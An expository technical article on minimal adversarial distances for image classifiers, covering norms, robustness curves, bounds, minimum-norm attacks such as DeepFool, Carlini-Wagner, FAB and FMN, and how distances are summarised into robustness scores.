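# Minimal adversarial distances and extreme-value robustness scores such as CLEVER

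## What is a minimal adversarial distance, and why report it instead of accuracy at one radius?

The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change to it that alters a classifier's decision. The idea comes from the study of adversarial robustness, a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs to mislead it. Researchers usually report robustness by fixing a maximum size of change and counting the inputs that the classifier still gets right when each may change by up to that size. They can instead measure how large a change to each input it takes to make the classifier err. Most published work concerns image classifiers, and the same datasets recur: MNIST (small grey pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

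### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, but the quantities below use the scores before that step. The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The prediction changes when any margin falls below zero.

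An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that the classifier puts in a different class, although the alteration δ is too small to have changed the right answer. That last clause is an assumption, as Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, make explicit: because δ is small, the old label should still be correct. Nothing in the mathematics checks it. With a large enough δ anyone can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, and a classifier that then changes its answer has done nothing wrong. So what matters is how small the change can be, and "small" needs a measure. Four are in common use:

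- l-infinity: the largest change to any single coordinate.
- l2: the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- l1: the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates.
- l0: the number of coordinates that change at all. Strictly this is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves it as it was, but the literature treats it as one.

With a norm chosen, and c(x) standing for the predicted class, the minimal adversarial distance is

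Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that c(x + δ) ≠ c(x).

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defined a classifier's robustness at a point this way, then presented an attack that searches for the minimum. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) instead required the altered input to be classified as something other than its true class. The two definitions agree on every input that the classifier gets right. On an input that it gets wrong, the second definition gives a distance of zero, while *DeepFool*'s, which uses the predicted label, still gives the distance to the nearest boundary. Pintor and colleagues also required x + δ to be a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which can make the distance larger.

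### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier the minimum has a formula. Take two classes and two coordinates, with the margin

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

At the point (3, 4) the margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. To reach the boundary, a change must lower the margin by 20, and the smallest change that does so depends on how we measure its size.

In l-infinity, a perturbation of size t can lower both coordinates by t, which reduces the margin by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the distance is 20/7. In l1, the size is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The best perturbation changes only x₂, where each unit removes 4 from the margin, so the distance is 20/4 = 5. In l2, the best direction is opposite to the weight vector (3, 4), which has length 5. Each unit then removes 5 from the margin, so the distance is 20/5 = 4.

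| Size of change in | Smallest change | Point reached | Fall in margin per unit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 |
| l2 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4 |
| l1 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) | 4 | 5 |

All three points lie exactly on the boundary, where the margin is zero, and any further step in the same direction flips the decision.

The fourth column holds the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of the weights (3, 4), in that order. Each is the dual of the norm in its row, meaning the norm that measures gradients when changes are measured in the row's norm. For changes in lp and gradients in lq, 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l2 pairs with itself and l-infinity pairs with l1. The dual norm appears because, by Hölder's inequality, a change δ can move the margin by at most ‖w‖q times ‖δ‖p, where w is the vector of weights. Moving the margin by 20 therefore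 requires a change of size at least 20/‖w‖q, and the changes in the table have exactly that size. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general result that, for any linear classifier, the distance is the absolute value of the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

The l0 distance in the example is 1, because changing x₂ alone is enough. If the coordinates were brightnesses that cannot go below zero, x₁ would have to change too, because lowering x₂ from 4 to 0 removes only 16 from the margin and leaves 4. The l0 distance would then rise to 2 and the l1 distance to 4 + 4/3, about 5.33. The other two distances would stay the same, since the nearest adversarial points in those norms have no negative coordinates.

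With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each other class, and the minimal distance is the distance to the nearest of these boundaries. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose that class's score is 2 below the predicted class's, and the gap can shrink by at most 1 per unit of change in the input. A third class's score is 3 below, but its gap can shrink by 5 per unit. The boundary with the second-highest-scoring class is then at distance 2, and the boundary with the third class is at distance 0.6.

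This geometry also applies to neural networks, but the formula no longer holds because the margin falls at different rates in different places. A gradient taken at x describes the boundary well only if the network is roughly linear between x and the boundary. Otherwise, we have to search for the minimal distance or prove a bound on it.

### From distances to the robustness curve

Robust accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change of size up to ε. This equals the share of inputs whose minimal distance Δ(x), by the true-label definition, is larger than ε. The robustness curve plots that share against ε. Göpfert and colleagues proposed these curves to replace measurements at single radii. They plotted the share of errors, so their curves rise with ε instead of falling.

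If a test set has five inputs with distances 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 3, the accuracy curve starts at 80%, because the classifier gets the input with distance 0 wrong even without a perturbation. Accuracy drops to 60% at radius 0.4, 40% at 0.9, 20% at 1.5 and 0% at 3. The list of distances determines the whole curve. One can recover the sorted list from the curve, but not which distance belongs to which input.

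The median of the list is 0.9, the radius at which the curve passes from 60% to 40%. With a test set of a thousand inputs, each step in the curve is a tenth of a percentage point high, and the median distance is the radius at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reported medians for this reason. They counted the distance as 0 for inputs that the network already got wrong and as infinite for inputs on which every attack failed. A single infinite distance makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the distances are infinite. Because inputs the network already gets wrong count as 0, a network with less than 50% accuracy on unaltered inputs has a median distance of 0, however robust it is on the inputs it gets right.

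An attack that searches for the smallest successful change also gives the model's accuracy at every radius from a single run, as Pintor and colleagues point out. A fixed-radius attack has to be run again for each new radius.

### What goes wrong at a single radius

Any comparison at one radius depends on the choice of radius, and researchers have seldom justified theirs. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for only one radius, and five considered the full range in any depth. The radii had become conventional, such as 0.1 or 0.3 in l-infinity for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit colour value.

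To see whether the choice mattered, they attacked five published CIFAR-10 networks, trained with different methods, at three l-infinity radii each. Their results, converted here from error rates to robust accuracy, were as follows.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on inputs altered by an attack) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
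| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, where only the undefended network does worse. The one-point gap at the bottom of the last column means little, but the fall from first place is far too large to be noise. All three radii are in the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so a paper could have presented any of these columns as its main result.

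The same thing happens with much closer radii. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues compared their own network with the best-known adversarially trained one, whose makers had claimed robustness up to an l-infinity radius of 0.3. The adversarially trained network did better at 0.3, but a variant of the new network did better at 0.35. A likely cause is that training against a fixed radius pushes the decision boundary only just past that radius. Risse and colleagues saw the curves for two networks bend at about the radius used in training, which they took as a possible sign of this effect. They also proved that such reversals can't be ruled out in general. For any two disjoint sets of radii, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every radius in the first set and the other does better at every radius in the second.

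How often this changes rankings in practice varies. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, re-ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks over ten l2 radii and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under l-infinity, only one pair of networks changed order beyond the radius that benchmarks normally use. On this evidence, someone comparing l-infinity defences at or above that radius would have been misled less often than the general argument suggests.

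Reporting a distance avoids the choice of radius, and it can still distinguish networks that all score 0% or 100% at a fixed radius. Suppose that every test input has a minimal adversarial distance of 1.1 for one network and 5 for another. Both networks score 100% at radius 1 and 0% at radius 6, yet the second withstands changes more than four times as large. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 0.0% accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The areas under their robustness curves were 1.3, 10.3 and 13.5, as percentages of the area under a reference curve that takes the largest distance any network achieved on each input. All three are weak compared with the best network in the set, at 87.7, but one is about ten times weaker than the other two, which accuracy at 8/255 doesn't show.

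Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty comparing attacks instead of networks in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. An attack's strength is hard to judge at a radius where accuracy is close to zero or close to its value on unaltered inputs, so they aimed for radii at which about half the inputs would still be classified correctly under the best attack. On MNIST alone, the radii for three networks were 0.33, 0.15 and 0.1.

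Accuracy at one radius is still useful when the application determines the radius. If an engineer knows that a sensor can be off by at most 0.02 per pixel, she needs the accuracy at 0.02. She couldn't work out from a median distance of 0.05 how many inputs have distances below 0.02. And when two models' curves of accuracy against radius cross, someone still has to decide which sizes of change matter in order to choose between them.

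A minimal distance also depends on the choice of norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve, because each distance is the same margin divided by a different constant. With a curved boundary, points at the same distance in one norm can be at different distances in another. Göpfert and colleagues showed this by placing points around a parabola so that all had an l2 distance of 1 but their l1 and l-infinity distances varied. Robustness in l-infinity does imply robustness in l2 at the same radius, since no change is larger in l-infinity than in l2, but that radius is usually small for l2. A CIFAR-10 network that is safe up to 8/255 in l-infinity is therefore safe up to 8/255, or about 0.03, in l2, where the usual radius is 0.5. Schott and colleagues found that the adversarially trained MNIST network that did so well at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 could be fooled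 by l2 and l0 changes about as small as those that fool undefended networks.

### Upper and lower bounds

The distances so far have been exact. For larger networks, researchers almost always report an upper or lower bound instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the CLEVER score, distinguishes an upper bound, a distance at which an adversarial example is known to exist, from a lower bound, a distance within which none exists.

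A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the minimum cannot be larger than a change that has already worked. In the linear example, an attack that altered only x₁ would succeed after a change of 20/3, about 6.67 in l2, which is a loose upper bound on the true distance of 4. A lower bound requires a proof, because it must hold for every change up to the stated size, including changes no attack has tried. In the linear example, Hölder's inequality proves a lower bound of exactly 4. For networks, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) started from adversarial examples found by an attack and used Reluplex, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network, to search for the true minimum. The test covered only ten MNIST images, and some runs still timed out.

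Showing that no change up to a given size alters the decision requires a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. An attack gives only an upper bound. If it succeeds at a distance of 2, the true minimum could be 1.9 or 0.01. If every attack fails, there is no upper bound either, and the failures don't establish a lower one. Robustness curves drawn from attacks therefore lie on or above the true curve and can overstate robustness, sometimes by nearly the full reported value. Logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% on reduced ImageNet images at an l-infinity radius of 16/255, but the best outside evaluation that Brendel and colleagues could cite had brought this down to 0.6%.

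Attack distances can also mislead when used to compare networks. If attacks find distances of 2 for one network and 3 for another, the second may still be less robust, because the attacks may have come close to the minimal distance on the first and overestimated it by a lot on the second. To show that the second network is more robust at an input, one needs a lower bound on its minimal distance that exceeds an upper bound on the first network's.

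Attacks miss the minimum because of problems such as poor settings or too few steps, but also because of gradient masking, a property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without removing its adversarial examples. An attack that follows those gradients fails or returns a distance well above the minimum, so the model looks more robust than it is.

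## How do attacks search for the smallest successful change?

For a linear classifier, a formula based on the weights gives the nearest point on the decision boundary. Attacks on neural networks use the gradient at the current point in place of the weights, take a step, and compute a new gradient at the new point. They differ mainly in how they keep the result close to the original input and in how much computation this takes. All the attacks below assume full access to the network, including its gradients.

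### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point and moves to the linear version's nearest decision boundary. It repeats this until the predicted class changes. If gₖ(x) is the margin of the originally predicted class over a rival class k, one iteration from xᵢ runs as follows.

1. For every rival class k, compute the margin gₖ(xᵢ) and its gradient ∇gₖ(xᵢ).
2. Estimate the l2 distance to each boundary as |gₖ(xᵢ)| / ‖∇gₖ(xᵢ)‖₂, and pick the class m for which this is smallest.
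3. Step to that linearised boundary: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − gₘ(xᵢ) ∇gₘ(xᵢ) / ‖∇gₘ(xᵢ)‖₂².
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise start again from xᵢ₊₁.

The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the final change by 1.02. For l-infinity, the attack instead divides the margin by the l1 norm of the gradient and moves every coordinate by the result, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero of the margin.

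A curved boundary in two dimensions shows the steps at work. Let the margin be

g(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4,

which is zero on an ellipse, and start just outside the ellipse at (1, 1).

| | Point | Margin g | Gradient | l2 distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 8) | 0 |
| After one step | (0.9706, 0.8824) | 0.0562 | (1.941, 7.059) | 0.1213 |
| After two steps | (0.9686, 0.8749) | 0.0002 | (1.937, 7.000) | 0.1289 |

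The squared length of the first gradient is 4 + 64 = 68, so the first step is −(2, 8)/68, or about (−0.029, −0.118). The second step is much shorter and brings the distance to about 0.129. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipse gives the true minimum distance, 0.12894.

After two steps the margin is still slightly positive, so the decision has not changed. More steps wouldn't change it, because this margin curves upwards everywhere, so its linear approximation always puts the boundary a little too close. The attack crosses the boundary only with the overshoot, which multiplies the change by 1.02 and gives a margin of about −0.018 at a distance of 0.1315. The reported distance is 2% above the minimum, nearly all of it due to the overshoot.

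Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations on real networks too. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, while the earlier optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds. DeepFool's changes were also slightly smaller on average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest successful change.

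### Why the same steps can fail on a deep network

At the nearest boundary point, the change from the original input must be parallel to the gradient of the margin, because otherwise moving along the boundary would bring the point closer to the input. DeepFool doesn't check this condition. Each step starts where the last one ended, and the update doesn't use the original input. This hardly matters on the ellipse, where the gradient turns by only about one degree between the start and the boundary. When the gradient turns a lot, the steps can end on a part of the boundary far from the nearest point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, gave this as the reason DeepFool typically makes a larger change than necessary.

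A worse failure happens when the gradient at the start contains no information about the nearest boundary at all. Many networks are built from units that output max(0, z), known as ReLUs, which have zero gradient while z is negative. Take a margin with one such unit,

g(x) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 10·max(0, x₂ − 0.5),

and start at (0, 0), where it equals 1. The gradient there is (−0.5, 0), because the unit is switched off. DeepFool steps to (2, 0), where the margin is exactly zero, and the overshoot takes it to 2.04. But raising x₂ past 0.5 switches the unit on, after which the margin drops very fast and reaches zero near x₂ = 0.6. The true minimal distance is about 0.60, less than a third of what DeepFool returns.

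The linear approximation was exact all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so following it more carefully would not have helped. Any attack that starts at the origin and only follows gradients will go the same way. A random starting point can fix this if it lands where x₂ is above 0.5. Deep networks contain many such units, and the attack cannot identify which inactive ones would have mattered.

### A penalty on distance

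An alternative is to make the size of the change part of what the attack minimises. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built their l2 attack on the problem

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ a valid image.

Here f measures how far the altered input is from being classified as the target class t. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, or zero once t has the highest score. The constant c weights success relative to distance.

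In the linear example with margin 20 and a gradient of length 5, c determines whether the optimiser reaches the boundary. For a change of length t in the best direction, the objective is t² + c(20 − 5t) up to the boundary at t = 4, and t² after that. If c is below 1.6, the minimum is at t = 2.5c, short of the boundary. With c = 1, for instance, the optimiser stops at t = 2.5 without finding an adversarial example. If c is 1.6 or more, the minimum is at exactly t = 4.

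Any large c would work on this problem, but not on a network. There, a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent follow the direction that lowers f fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search then ends at a worse solution. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but returned larger changes. They therefore used a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that worked. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Both distances come from the same attack, so the comparison doesn't show how close either was to the true minimum.

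Much of the attack's strength came from the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the best gave changes about three times smaller than the worst. Losses computed after the softmax did badly because their gradients vary so much during the search. One of them had an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. A c large enough to start the search is then far too large near the boundary. The scores before the softmax change almost linearly between the two points, so one value of c can work throughout.

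To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value. It also starts from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. Because real images store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, Carlini and Wagner rounded their results. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. Their changes were small enough for rounding to matter, though other work had mostly ignored it.

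The search is slow. In their comparison of objectives, each search used 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image and target class. To find the smallest change that reaches any other class, one runs the attack against every other class and keeps the closest result. Software libraries run shorter versions with their own limits. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of one such library, describes a search that stops once c exceeds an upper bound. On a network whose scores change very little with the input, the c needed may lie above that bound, in which case the attack would fail because of the library's setting rather than the network's robustness.

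### Following the boundary

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack of Croce and Hein, keeps DeepFool's linearisation and adds a pull towards the original input. At each iteration it finds the nearest linearised boundary and two points on it, one closest to the current point and one closest to the original input. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, pushed slightly further to help it cross the boundary. The weight on the original input's point is small when the current point is near the boundary, because the linear approximation is only reliable close to where the attack computed it. Both points have to be valid images, and FAB finds the closest valid ones exactly, whereas DeepFool cuts off out-of-range values after stepping, which can leave it short of the boundary. Whenever FAB crosses, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there, following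 the boundary inwards. At the end, three rounds of a modified binary search along the line to the original input remove most of the remaining overshoot. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its result. It can also restart from random points at half the smallest distance found so far. In the ReLU example, these points are about 1 from the origin, and a third of them have x₂ above 0.5 and so reveal the nearer boundary.

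### The fast minimum-norm attack

The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack searches inside a ball around the original input and keeps changing the ball's radius. It doesn't balance distance against success, so it has no constant c to search for. Pintor and colleagues developed it from DDN (decoupling direction and norm), an earlier l2 attack, and extended the idea to l0, l1 and l-infinity.

Let L(x) be the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so L(x) is negative when the network misclassifies x. The attack starts with δ = 0 and no stored result, then repeats the following round K times.

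1. **Measure.** Compute L at x + δ, and its gradient ∇L.
2. **Set the radius ε.** There are three cases:
   - If the attack hasn't found an adversarial example yet, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q, where q is the dual of p.
   - If it has found one before, but the current point is not adversarial, ε grows to ε(1 + γ).
   - If the current point is adversarial, the attack stores δ as the best result so far, unless a smaller one is already stored. Then ε shrinks to ε(1 − γ), or to the size of the stored result if that is smaller still.
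3. **Step.** Replace δ by δ − α ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂.
4. **Project.** If δ is now larger than ε, replace it with the nearest change of size ε.
5. **Clip.** Cut off any pixel values of x + δ that fall outside 0 to 1.

After K rounds, the attack returns the stored result.

The first case of the radius rule uses the same first-order estimate as DeepFool, which adds the distance covered so far to the estimated distance still to go. This gets the attack to the boundary quickly. After the first success, the right radius is probably close to the current one, so the attack no longer needs the estimate and small percentage changes are enough.

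Dividing the gradient by its l2 length means that α alone determines how far the attack moves, even though the gradient's size differs enormously between networks and between places in the same network. The projection depends on the norm. For l2, the attack scales δ down to length ε. For l-infinity, it clips each coordinate to between −ε and ε. For l1, it uses a standard algorithm that moves all coordinates towards zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero. For l0, it keeps the ε coordinates largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero.

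Both γ and α shrink over the run, following half a cosine wave:

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

and likewise for α. The value falls slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end.

On the ellipse, with α starting at 1 and γ at 0.05, FMN's first radius is 0.1213, and the attack lands on the same point as DeepFool's first step. In the second round, the step follows the gradient at that point, and the projection pulls the result back to the second radius, 0.12895 from the original input. This turns the change towards the right direction and sets its length. The new point lies just inside the ellipse, so FMN finds an adversarial example after two rounds, about 0.004% above the true minimum and without an overshoot.

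The attack has no way to detect that it is nearly finished, so it cuts the radius ε by 5% to 0.1225, where no adversarial example exists. The radius then grows to 0.1286, which is still too small, and to 0.1351, where the attack succeeds again but with a larger change than the one it has stored. If γ did not decay, ε would keep swinging by about 5%. As γ shrinks, the swings get smaller and the points the attack tries converge to the boundary.

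Because the ball is always centred on the original input, the attack moves along the boundary until the change and the gradient line up, a condition that DeepFool doesn't check. The result is therefore a local minimum at best. In the ReLU example, FMN starting from the origin would still end at a distance of about 2. Pintor and colleagues therefore also let FMN start from an image of another class, first using a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to get close to the boundary.

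### The 2021 experiments

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used four MNIST networks, one of them undefended, and three CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. They compared FMN with DDN, the Carlini-Wagner attack, FAB, and a boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues that starts from an adversarial image. Each attack could query the network 1,000 times per run. The researchers tuned the attacks both by choosing the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image and by choosing one setting for all images.

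The table gives median distances for two of the networks, with the best competing attack for each. The MNIST network had adversarial training against l-infinity changes, and the CIFAR-10 network against l2 changes.

| Network and norm | FMN, best run per image | Best rival, best run per image | FMN, one setting | Best rival, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l0 | 9 | 8 | 33 | 152 |
| MNIST, l1 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 4.18 | 49.83 |
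| MNIST, l2 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.336 |
| CIFAR-10, l0 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 8.26 | 8.62 | 9.52 | 17.13 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

When the comparison used each attack's best run on each image, FMN performed about as well as the best alternative. It did better when each attack had to use one setting for all images, mostly in l0 and l1. People usually run attacks that way, so the advantage has some practical value. But it mainly suggests that FMN is easy to use, rather than that it finds smaller changes than a well-tuned alternative.

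The Carlini-Wagner attack did poorly on the MNIST network, with a median l2 distance of 4.22 even when the best run was kept for each image. It ran for only a small fraction of the 200,000 steps its inventors had used, which mostly explains the result. On another MNIST network, trained with a provable bound on the loss, FMN did worse than DDN in l2, with 0.94 against 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspected that the cause was noisy gradients and flat regions around the images, which hinder FMN's first steps.

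FMN converged quickly, as measured by the number of queries it took to come within 10% of the distance it would reach after 1,000. For attacks that accept any wrong class, it took fewer than 100 queries in 24 of the 28 combinations of network and norm. On the undefended MNIST network, it took between 9 and 22. The slowest case was l1 on the network trained with a provable bound, at 631. In l2, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 110 queries on the undefended network, while FMN needed 16. These counts measure how soon an attack stops improving, so an attack that gets stuck early also scores well.

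They also compared FMN with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack at a fixed radius, on two ordinary ImageNet networks. At an l2 radius of 0.15, FMN fooled one network on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. On the other network, the two attacks tied in l-infinity. Searching for the smallest change thus did not lower the success rate at a given radius, at least on networks without defences.

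### What later attacks change

FMN as published fixes the loss, the way of taking steps and the step-size decay. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes all three interchangeable and lets a program choose among them for each network. Each combination pairs one of three losses with either ordinary gradient descent, using one of two ways to decrease the step size, or one of two optimisers that adapt their own step sizes, which gives 12 combinations. For each one, Bayesian optimisation tunes the numerical settings. It fits a statistical model that predicts the median distance for given settings, uses the model to pick the next settings to try, and stops after 32 trials. *HO-FMN* also drops the first-order estimate of the radius and starts with an infinitely large ball, because early tests showed that the estimate sped up the first steps but barely affected the final distance.

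On each of nine CIFAR-10 networks, the top-ranked combination used a loss that divides the difference in scores by a gap between the network's highest scores. This loss doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores, which makes the step size easier to tune. On two of three ImageNet networks, however, FMN's original loss ranked first.

Mura and colleagues measured l-infinity robust accuracy at the usual radii, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. After tuning, the top-ranked combination lowered this accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original FMN did on all 12 networks. Evaluating with the default settings would therefore have overstated the robustness of all of them.

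HO-FMN's advantage over APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN did better on all but two of the CIFAR-10 networks, but they use the best of three tuned combinations for each network. With only the top-ranked combination, HO-FMN beats the better of two APGD variants on four networks, ties on one and loses on four, mostly by less than a percentage point. It wins on all three ImageNet networks. On one batch of 128 images, HO-FMN found minimal distances in about 5 seconds, while a binary search over radii with APGD took 18 to 20 seconds and gave nearly the same median. The 5 seconds exclude tuning, which took about 263 seconds per combination and has to be redone for every new network.

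The l0 norm needs a different approach, because the number of changed coordinates jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation,

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 to a pixel adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack minimises a sparsity term, which is this sum divided by the number of coordinates, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the classification is right and 0 once it is wrong. The sparsity term never exceeds 1, so it has little influence until the attack succeeds. After that, it is the only term left to reduce. As in FMN, there is no weight between the two terms to search for.

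Minimising a smooth sum leaves many coordinates with tiny nonzero changes, each of which would add one to the l0 distance. After every step, σ-zero therefore resets to zero all changes smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises when the current point is adversarial, to remove more coordinates, and falls when it isn't. These adjustments shrink with the step size, and the attack keeps the successful change that alters the fewest coordinates. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 of their networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that σ-zero found smaller changes, succeeded more often and needed less computation than every rival attack they tried.

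Distances in l0 are comparable only if the attacks count changes in the same way. σ-zero counts the three colour values of a pixel separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Carlini and Wagner normally counted a pixel once, however many of its colour values had changed. Changing all three colour values of one pixel is therefore a distance of 3 for σ-zero and 1 for Carlini and Wagner.

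The most recent of these attacks, by Scionis and colleagues, turns APGD from a fixed-radius method into a minimum-norm one by adjusting the radius separately for each image. APGD was already among the best attacks for l1 and l-infinity at a given radius. In the new version, the radius starts at the first-order estimate and, as in FMN, moves towards the best result after a success and grows after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example so far. For l1, it keeps APGD's sparse steps.

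In the same work, a greedy procedure divided 4,000 queries per image among seven minimum-norm attacks, always adding queries where they improved the combined result most per query. Both forward and backward passes through the network count as queries. Each attack's share of the queries gives an idea of how FMN compares with the others five years on.

| Norm | Minimum-norm APGD | σ-zero | FMN | Other attacks |
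|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | not available | 3,200 | 200 | 600 |
| l1 | 2,900 | not available | 300 | 800 |
| l2 | 1,600 | not available | 0 | 2,400 |
| l-infinity | 3,200 | not available | 800 | 0 |

An attack with a small share may still be strong by itself, because the procedure rewards only improvements on what the other attacks have already found. FMN also converges early enough that a few hundred queries often achieve most of the improvement it can make.

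## How are many distances turned into one number, and what does that number hide?

A minimum-norm attack returns one distance per input, so a test on 1,000 images gives 1,000 distances. Researchers usually condense these into a single number for each network, but they do it in different ways. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some papers report success rates at a fixed radius and others report median distances, so their results can't be compared reliably.

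### The summaries in use

Four summaries of distance are common: the median, the mean, the mean after dividing each distance by the size of its input, and the area under the robustness curve. Each needs a rule for inputs the network already gets wrong, and another for inputs where the attack failed and so found no distance.

For the **median**, Pintor and colleagues followed the convention of Schott and colleagues, with 0 for a misclassified input and infinity for a failure.

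The **mean** can also count misclassified inputs as 0, but it can't count failures as infinity, so anyone reporting a mean has to leave the failures out or give them a finite value.

***DeepFool*'s average** divides each distance by the length of the input:

ρ = (1/n) Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂,

where r(x) is the change that the attack found for input x and n is the number of inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 0.2 for one MNIST network, so on average the change was a fifth as long as the image itself. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the figure was 0.0019, or about one part in 500. The division puts datasets with very different image sizes on a common scale, but it also brings in the brightness of each image. A change of length 1 counts as 0.1 on an image of length 10 and as 0.05 on a brighter one of length 20. Subtracting a constant from every pixel, a common preprocessing step,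 alters the lengths of the images but not the distances, so the same network can get a different score.

*DeepFool* uses the predicted label rather than the true one, so a misclassified image adds its distance to this average instead of counting as 0. CaffeNet, another ImageNet network, scored 0.0027, about 40% higher than GoogLeNet, although it misclassified 42.6% of the unaltered images and GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3%. If the misclassified images had the same average distance as the rest, counting them as 0 would cut CaffeNet's lead to just under 20%.

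*DeepFool*'s formula has no rule for inputs on which the attack fails. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* documents a software library that uses the same average, under the name "empirical robustness", but takes it only over the inputs on which the attack succeeds. A stronger attack can therefore make a network look more robust. Suppose five inputs of length 1 have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 2, 3 and 4. A weak attack that succeeds only on the first two gives an average of 0.15, while a strong attack that succeeds on all five gives 1.86, about twelve times as high.

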